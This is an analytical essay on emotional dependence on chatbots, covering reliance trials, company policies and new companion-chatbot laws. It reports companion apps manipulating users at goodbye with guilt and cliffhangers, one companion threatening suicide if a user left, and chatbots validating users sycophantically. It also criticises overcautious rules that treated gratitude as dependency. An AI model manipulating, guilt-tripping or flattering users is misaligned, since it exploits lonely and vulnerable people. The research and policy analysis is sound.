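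The developer could also cut the builder off, as OpenAI did to FoloToy. If a toy bear is talking to children about sex, the developer should do this the same day. But if it cut off the grief app over a few missing reports, Walter would lose his evening conversations overnight, perhaps just as his nurse was persuading him to go back to Sunday lunch. The developer should instead stop the app from accepting new users, give the hospice time to reach the existing ones, and then withdraw the model, unless the app is too dangerous to run for another few weeks.

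## Trials of chatbot reliance: can design keep users independent?

If Walter had never come to need his grief app every evening, he would lose much less when it closed. It is partly an empirical question whether its makers could have designed it to prevent that need. Researchers have changed how a chatbot talks, or how much help it gives, and observed how people did afterwards. They have learned a good deal about schoolwork but much less about companionship.

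### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial of emotional dependence, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which meant feeling that they needed the chatbot and minding separation from it.

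These features made little difference. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than those with text (a regression estimate of −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). Those given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent (−0.06), which is surprising if one expects talk about feelings to create attachment.

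People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly might have turned to ChatGPT for that reason. The trial therefore shows that heavy use and dependence go together, but not which causes the other.

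The comparison between voice and text has a related problem. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 for people with text. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that effect. A company therefore can't conclude from this trial that giving its chatbot an engaging voice would make users less dependent overall.

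The trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. The average participant used the chatbot for barely more than the required five minutes, and most had never used a companion app. After a week, participants' average dependence score was 1.45 out of 5. We can therefore learn little from the trial about people like those who mourned GPT-4o.

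### Hints and answers in schoolwork

Dependence is easier to measure in education, because a researcher can take the chatbot away and set a test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that the experiment took place at a school in Turkey, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes, another had a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers, and a third had a tutor that gave hints designed by teachers. Both tutors ran on GPT-4.

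During practice, students with the answer-giving tutor got grades 48% higher than the group without AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor 127% higher. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had been given answers did 17% worse than the group without AI. They had used the tutor as a "crutch". Students who had been given hints did about as well as the group without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, cautions that this result suggests "but [does] not establish[]" that design prevents the harm.

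The trial could have missed a small loss. The hints didn't visibly improve what students could do alone, although their practice grades had more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have badly misjudged both tutors.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. This is some reason to think the school result wasn't peculiar to GPT-4, but both models are older and much weaker than the ones students use today.

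Later trials show that even an ordinary chatbot needn't harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI did better on tests taken without it, both immediately and a week later. The advantage lasted for those who asked for explanations but not for those who had AI write the essay. But the students chose how to use AI, and probably fewer than ten had it do all the writing. Both groups also spent about the same time on the task, whereas a student at home might use ChatGPT to finish early.

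Two researchers from the Turkish experiment also worked on the largest follow-up, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The team helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later, and compared scores on exams taken without AI. Scores rose, but the trial couldn't show which tools were responsible.

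*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested the order of help more directly, with data science students who were learning to write hints for others. Some students got AI help immediately, while others got it only after making their own attempt. The table gives the later results. A gain of 0.32 standard deviations would move a median student up to about the 63rd percentile.

| Trial | Kind of AI help | Result without AI, compared with no AI or usual teaching | Main limit |
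|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Answers | 17% lower | Four sessions at one school |
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints | No detectable difference | May have missed a small loss |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary chatbot | 0.28 standard deviations higher at once, 0.21 a week later | One short task |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors | 0.32 standard deviations higher | Many different tools, mostly in applied science and mathematics |
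| *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* | Immediate | 4.75 out of 10, against 5.70 | 20 students in each group |
| *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* | After the student's own attempt | 5.67 out of 10, against 5.70 | Only 15 students had this help |

Students may not like the tutor that is best for them. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a trial with 132 programming students, the tutor that asked questions and had full information about their work got the lowest ratings. The researchers worry that frustrated students will switch to a general chatbot, in which case the tutor won't protect their skills.

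### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower people by leaving them with false beliefs or value judgments that weren't really theirs, or by leading them to act against their own values. They don't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself, since few people are worse off for navigating by GPS instead of the stars.

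The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest across 50 or more exchanges, and apparently sent its messages almost word for word. Some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

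Users nevertheless gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the researchers rated as moderately or severely risky. Companies use people's ratings to train their models, so they may be training the models to encourage reliance that people later regret. But a thumbs-up isn't always a mistake. A shy man may be glad of a script for asking someone out, and still be glad of it years later. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they saw single conversations and usually couldn't tell what people did next.

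### Companions that won't say goodbye

Time spent with a chatbot is an even worse guide to whether it is doing someone good, because some apps manipulate users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, such as those that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

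In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they stayed for another 16 seconds if it simply wished them well and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Four other manipulative replies also kept people longer. Enjoyment didn't explain any of these effects. Curiosity partly explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger partly explained why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave.

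The experiment shows that a company can increase use without giving people anything they enjoy. But an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot isn't dependence, and the experiment can't show what such replies do over a year. In another experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially if the companion sounded needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a reason to drop the crudest tactics, though they might replace them with subtler ones.

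Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe what can happen over months. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most participants also shared parts of their chats. One man was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion. When he told it that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. A woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. Another user had based the companion on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the company may not have planned the threat. The interviews can't show how common such behaviour is.

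Some people leave AI companions without much trouble. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which also reports on 16 participants, describes a woman who began a relationship with an AI after a break-up and gradually lost interest as she recovered. That seems a good way for dependence to end. A companion that asks its user to worry about its loneliness interferes with this by giving her a reason to stay after her own need has passed.

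### What the laboratories' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about reliance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says that reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. It should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about our ..." is.

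OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which has included a section called "Respect real-world ties" since October 2025. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe describing the section's aim as "avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". On this description, OpenAI is warier of emotional reliance in general, while Anthropic tries to distinguish good reliance from bad.

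OpenAI has published some tests of how its models behave in practice. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 made replies that broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance about 80% less common. Clinicians who reviewed replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not their effects on users. A chatbot can tell a lonely man that he deserves human company, and he may still never phone anyone. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

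A company can also be too cautious. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* criticises 2025 instructions that told Claude to prevent emotional attachment and treated remarks such as "talking to you helps" as signs of dependency. Most people who say this are only being polite or grateful. One reader added that someone with no other relationships might start with a chatbot and go on to form some, and that a colder chatbot would make this harder.

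### Endorsement on reflection

Anthropic's test has clear advantages over ratings and a general suspicion of reliance. It doesn't require self-sufficiency of people who would rather spend their time on something else, which the independent living activists would have appreciated. People can also sometimes judge the effects of AI fairly well. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who had been allowed to use it gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it.

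But those students had used AI for half an hour and had just taken a test. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year may be using judgment that the chatbot has helped to form. That would make their approval a less reliable test of whether the reliance is good for them, though they need such a test more than the students did. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It told her that backing away was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its opinion more often. If she approves of this reliance now, that may be partly because of what the chatbot told her. A man whose chatbot has agreed with his conspiracy theory may also endorse relying on it, as the only adviser that seems to take him seriously.

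Reflection can also lead users to give up a chatbot that helps them. A widower, for example, might be so ashamed of needing a chatbot that he stops using it, even though it helps him sleep.

Anthropic could say more about what counts as proper reflection. A person who relies on a chatbot should know what the reliance is doing to her and what the company gains from it, and she should have somewhere else to turn. Some time without the chatbot might also help, though two miserable weeks could make her want it back whether or not it was good for her. Asking her before she starts using it would avoid this problem, but she would then know very little about what she was agreeing to.

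A better method might be to ask users at the start what they want from the chatbot, and to return to their answers later. Suppose Walter had said in March that he wanted help getting through the evenings until he felt able to see people. In July, the app could remind him of this and mention that he had stopped going to Sunday lunch. He would be entitled to answer that his aims had changed, but he would at least have compared his present habits with a judgment he made before the app could influence him.

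The test also usually requires Claude to guess what someone would endorse on reflection, because few people say. A company that benefits from continued use has an interest in Claude guessing that people would endorse their reliance, so outsiders should check those guesses. A person also doesn't gain control over a provider by approving of her dependence on it. Anthropic expects its document to change in important ways, and someone who endorses relying on Claude as it is now hasn't endorsed relying on whatever replaces it.

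### Where help and dependence rise together

A tutor can often separate help from dependence, because a student who needs an explanation today usually wants to manage without it later. The best-supported ways to preserve skill are giving hints and waiting to help until the student has made an attempt. A plain goodbye from the chatbot is the best-supported design for preserving choice. It needs no new technology, and in the experiment it let people leave within seconds.

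No trial has yet shown that a design preserves users' ties with other people. Fang and colleagues found only weak, statistically uncertain evidence that people who used the engaging voice socialised more than those who used text, and only after adjusting for time. OpenAI's replies encouraging human contact may help, but the company hasn't reported whether users then saw more of their friends.

Companion chatbots are hard to design for independence because the features that comfort people also make them attached. Chen and Hiniker's participants felt understood when their companions remembered small details, and this brought them closer to the companions. One autistic man thought his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it seemed to share his experience and helped his mental health. A designer can't give him the equivalent of a tutor's hint, because Socratic questions about a bad day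 would probably make it worse.

A designer can still remove pleas and cliffhangers, which keep people talking without comforting them, and can make it easier to turn to someone else. Researchers could test this by randomly giving bereaved families either an ordinary companion app or one that also offers to arrange visits and phone calls. After six months, they could compare how often each group saw friends and relatives and how they coped with a week without the app. They should also check whether users of the modified app still felt comforted, since an app could reduce dependence just by being less useful.

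## Companion chatbot laws: who counts as vulnerable and what is owed

Companies that profit from long conversations have little reason to make their chatbots easier to leave, and several governments have begun to set out what these companies owe their users. Most of the new laws focus on people under 18 and people who talk about suicide, and none does much for other adults who have become too dependent on a chatbot.

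### What is in force, and what changes in 2027

According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, except for a reporting duty that starts in July 2027. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition may well include a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what the system can do, not on how the company sells it.

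The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was, and must have a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

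On 10 September 2026 California enacted a stricter law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*) limits children to an hour with a companion chatbot at a time and two hours a day, and turns off the chatbot's push notifications and its memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, or "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". That last clause addresses dependence directly, even when there is no crisis.

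These duties begin on 1 July 2027. But SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, and it does not delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the state will seemingly require no break reminders for children in the first six months of 2027. Another bill could close this gap, and LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows that one amending the same section was before an Assembly committee in July.

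New York's first companion law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025 (Nelson Mullins, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). It protects users of every age. Section 1701 requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1701*, 2026). Section 1702 requires that users be told at the start of an interaction, and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1702*, 2026).

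Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). From 1 January 2027, it will forbid twelve "unsafe" features for minors. These include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and anything implying a personal relationship with the user (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). A chatbot also won't be able to use personal matters that a child told it more than twelve hours earlier. The Oregon Legislature has passed a bill with a further restriction on chatbots that pretend to depend emotionally on a child.

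Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts a person's behaviour, intentionally or not, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's examples of people in such a social or economic situation are those in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, so it is doubtful whether a lonely widower counts.

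China came closest to regulating dependence among adults. Its December 2025 draft rules would have required providers to warn users against excessive use and intervene when they showed signs of addiction (LexisNexis, *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction*). The final rules appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover services that provide "sustained" emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). For minors, they forbid content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules also include special provisions for elderly users and require providers to assess a service's safety before launch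 and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who bears the duty | Who is protected | What triggers it | Does it cover dependence itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force; duties to minors apparently end on 1 January 2027 | Operator | Everyone, with extra duties to known minors | Suicidal statements, a chatbot that could pass for human, or knowledge that a user is a minor | Only through break reminders for minors |
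| California, SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Operator | Under-18s | The user's age | Yes, through time limits and the clause on emotional reliance |
| New York, Article 47 | In force | Operator | Everyone | Suicidal statements; the start of a conversation and every three hours | No |
| New York, Article 48 | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 | Operator | Under-18s, and adults whose age the operator hasn't checked | The user's age | Indirectly, by banning features that simulate a relationship |
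| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses the system | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploitation that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Only if it involves such exploitation and harm |
| China's interim measures | In force | Provider | Users generally, with special rules for minors and the elderly | Offering sustained emotional interaction to the public | The draft required intervention at signs of addiction; the final rules restrict content that promotes harmful habits in minors |

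The American laws barely address companies that train models for others to use. If a toy maker puts a developer's model in a talking bear, the toy maker is the operator. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, make a similar complaint about China's measures in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, and want the measures to distinguish the duties of direct and indirect providers.

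Operators have these duties whether or not they agreed to them, and New York voids any contract term that waives liability for violating Article 48. But Goodin would find it odd that operators owe the adults who depend most on a chatbot hardly more than they owe people who tried it once.

### Proposals for a general duty of care

Some campaigners think lists of forbidden features aren't enough. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Both would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for it, and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires this now. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments and have a strong motive to prioritize engagement. According to leaked documents, for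 example, Meta trained chatbots to bring users back by messaging them first.

The group also mentions that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. This strengthens the case for testing before release rather than relying on lawsuits afterwards, because a right to damages is worth little if the company that owes them has no money.

Earlier versions of California's SB 1119, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot didn't pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The enacted law drops this general duty but keeps the specific measures. OpenAI supported the law, saying that it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

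Opponents worry that broad rules will make companies exclude children altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill partly for this reason. The bill, California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have barred children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports Newsom's concern that this could unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it targeted the most harmful features and would have left educational tools alone. But a language model can produce almost any sentence, so few companies could honestly say that theirs was incapable of producing a harmful one.

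A duty of reasonable care is easier to meet than AB 1064, because it requires sensible precautions rather than a guarantee. But it is vaguer than SB 1119. A small company can tell whether it has switched off push notifications, but not whether a jury will think it did enough, so its lawyer may advise it to turn children away. SB 1119's list, however, covers only the tricks legislators already know about, while a duty of care would also cover features invented later. It seems best to have both, and to let a company that has followed the list and tested its product properly use this as evidence that it took reasonable care.

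The campaigners' proposal, like SB 1119, concerns minors. It would do nothing for Walter, the 74-year-old widower with the grief app.

### Layers instead of labels

In 2009 the philosopher Florencia Luna objected to lists of vulnerable groups in research ethics and suggested thinking of vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. Like Goodin, she thinks a person is vulnerable in relation to someone and with respect to something. Walter's bereavement adds one layer, living alone adds another, and an app that remembers his wife's name adds a third. If his daughter moves in next door, the layer from living alone may disappear. Labelling him "elderly" would miss all of this, and the label would apply equally to a contented man of 74 who uses the same app to check facts about cricket.

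Luna's view resembles that of Rogers and colleagues, who sort vulnerability by its source, but it is more useful for deciding when protection should end. If a person is vulnerable because of several circumstances, we can ask which of them still hold, whereas protection based on who he is never has to stop.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chatbots that talk as if they cared about the user. It rejects the two usual ways of regulating them, which are to restrict them equally for everyone and to give listed groups extra protection.

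They first object that uniform restriction takes away real benefits, citing research in which companion chatbots helped some isolated students who were thinking about suicide. They also argue that the harm comes from how a relationship develops rather than from particular words, so a chatbot that says "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can do as much damage as a more affectionate one if it is available without limit. Finally, they argue that people who can't get emotional support from a regulated chatbot may turn to an unregulated one.

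The argument about words is correct, but it is an objection only to rules about words. A limit of two hours a day restricts how a relationship can develop, and a legislature could apply it to everyone. The better objection to that limit is that it would insult adults and cut off a housebound woman whom a third hour would not harm.

Xu and colleagues argue that lists of vulnerable groups fail because nobody can complete them. Bereaved people, carers, refugees and people with chronic illnesses all have a good claim to be included, and many people belong to several groups whose rules may conflict. A list also treats vulnerability as permanent, although someone may become vulnerable after a divorce, for example. Labelling people as vulnerable can also stigmatise them or give others an excuse to ignore what they say they need.

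These objections apply more strongly to China's rules than to California's law, which lists only minors. Age is relatively easy to define and changes on a known date. Dong and Wang criticise China's rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard, and propose adding users' mental condition. Xu and colleagues would presumably regard this as another item on a list that will never end, and a particularly sensitive one, since a company would have to find out who is mentally ill.

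### Protection triggered by the situation

Xu and colleagues would base protection on the "vulnerability situation", a combination of circumstances that makes a given kind of sympathetic reply more likely to cause serious harm. It has four elements, none of which need be dangerous on its own: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the direction the relationship is taking, and the product's design and setting. In Walter's case these are his grief, his talk about his wife, the app's increasing tendency to answer as her, and a design that makes it remember everything and ask after him every evening.

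They describe five types of situation, which can overlap:

- In a physical situation, someone's safety is at risk, and a soothing reply may delay them from getting help. It also includes long-term illness or disability, which needs practical support and not a crisis line.
- In an emotional situation, someone is under so much strain that a clumsy reply or endless reassurance makes things worse.
- In a cognitive situation, the chatbot may mislead someone, for example by agreeing with a false belief until the agreement looks like evidence.
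- In an autonomy situation, someone's decisions are passing to the chatbot, or another person is putting pressure on them.
- In a relational situation, attachment to the chatbot is starting to crowd out other people.

Group membership still matters in this scheme, but only as what Xu and colleagues call a "prior". It raises the starting level of protection and gives some considerations more weight, without determining how the chatbot should respond.

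### A widower

Walter's case is a good test of the existing laws, and they handle it badly. He isn't suicidal, so no crisis protocol applies. New York's law would require the app to tell him every three hours that it isn't human, which he already knows. China's provision for the elderly might cover him, but not a 44-year-old widower in the same condition.

The situational approach handles Walter's case better. By June, his situation makes him emotionally and relationally vulnerable, and also cognitively vulnerable if he has begun to think that his wife is really answering. Xu and colleagues would have the app acknowledge his loss, avoid endearments and claims of special understanding, and gently encourage him to see other people. Presumably it would also have to stop speaking as his wife. Stopping overnight would repeat Luka's mistake with Replika, but Xu and colleagues prefer measures that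 are reversible and proportionate to the danger. The app could start by asking whether he would like to ring his daughter about Sunday lunch.

Walter might say no. Xu and colleagues require chatbots to let users dispute an assessment, and to treat a user's account of himself as evidence, not as a symptom. But they also warn that people rarely notice themselves becoming dependent, that satisfied users may have handed over their judgement, and that agreement is never authorisation. A company could use these warnings to dismiss anything Walter said, treating a complaint as a sign of attachment and contentment as a sign that he was too attached to see the problem.

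How much his objection counts should depend on the size of the intervention. If he refuses a suggestion about lunch, the app should drop it. Before changing how it talks to him, the app should explain why and give him time. It should override him only when he is in serious danger, for example if he writes that he has stopped taking his heart pills to join his wife.

### A girl with no warning signs

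Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl chats with a companion chatbot about school and football for twenty minutes every evening. She is cheerful, sleeps well and sees her friends, so a system that screens for dangerous situations would not detect any.

Xu and colleagues think the main risk to children is that thousands of ordinary conversations with a chatbot teach them what to expect from a relationship before they are able to question it. A companion that is always available and never cross is a misleading example of a friend. Nothing a child says reveals this risk, so age is the only available warning sign, and Xu and colleagues accept that it should bring extra protection in advance.

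This is sensible, but they concede more than they admit. They reject protection "triggered by group identity alone", yet the girl would receive exactly that. They call the prior defeasible, meaning that evidence could outweigh it, but if the risk never shows in her conversations, it is hard to say what that evidence would be. For children like her, the situational approach works much like a group rule. The remaining difference is that it wouldn't exclude her from chatbots, but California's law doesn't exclude her either.

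A fixed rule also has the advantage that parents can understand it and a prosecutor can check whether a company obeyed it. It would be very hard to prove that a chatbot had overlooked a relational situation. But a fixed rule will deprive some children of something harmless or even useful. New York bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Read literally, the ban might stop a chatbot from asking a boy how he is feeling when he mentions that nobody spoke to him at school all week. California's rule against encouraging emotional reliance is better targeted, because it lets the chatbot ask him and then suggest someone he could talk to.

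Age rules affect adults too, because a company has to find out who is a child. In California, an operator can check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. New York lets an operator offer features banned for children only to users whose age it has checked. An adult who won't prove their age may therefore face the uniform restriction that Xu and colleagues oppose.

### What the chatbot would have to know

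Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relational situations are visible only over many conversations. To notice that Walter has stopped visiting his daughter, the app has to compare his conversations in July with those in March. They try to limit the intrusion by having the system infer no more than it needs and by letting each assessment expire when the situation ends. The app needn't decide or record that Walter is depressed. But it would still need his old conversations, and anyone who obtained them could quickly work out that label.

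Privacy and protection conflict most sharply in New York's twelve-hour rule. The rule stops a chatbot from using a child's old confidences to seem like a friend, but it has no exception for safety, so a chatbot can't use what a girl said on Monday to detect on Friday that she has sounded worse every day. A court might decide that the rule doesn't cover separate monitoring software, because such software isn't a feature of the companion. California's restriction on memory is better here because it exempts information needed for a child's safety.

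Monitoring also gives the company more power, because it could use the same software that detects when Walter is lonely enough to need his daughter to find the moment he is lonely enough to buy a more expensive subscription. SB 1119 forbids operators to sell children's personal information or to use what children say in conversation to target advertisements. SB 243 contains no equivalent rule for adults. A law that required companies to look for dependence in adults should forbid them to use what they find for anything except protection, and someone outside the company should check that it complies.

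Users may hide things if they are monitored. Xu and colleagues criticise group-based rules because people learn which disclosures lead to restrictions, but the same would happen with rules based on situations. If Walter finds that he gets a lecture when he mentions missed lunches, he will stop mentioning them. He is more likely to be frank if he knows what the app looks for and has agreed to what it will do.

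Children can't agree to this as freely, and telling their parents isn't always safe. When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, SB 1119 requires the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher reports that the bill requires operators to alert parents, which omits the second option. The operator can't choose to notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, which matters when a child is desperate because of what is happening at home. If it does notify a parent, it must tell the child.

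Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations and respond well to them. That is a reason to keep fixed rules for children and crisis protocols for everybody, and to use situational judgements mainly for offers that an adult can decline. Walter may have missed three Sunday lunches because his daughter was on holiday. If the app can only ask him about it, misjudging his situation leads to one unnecessary question.
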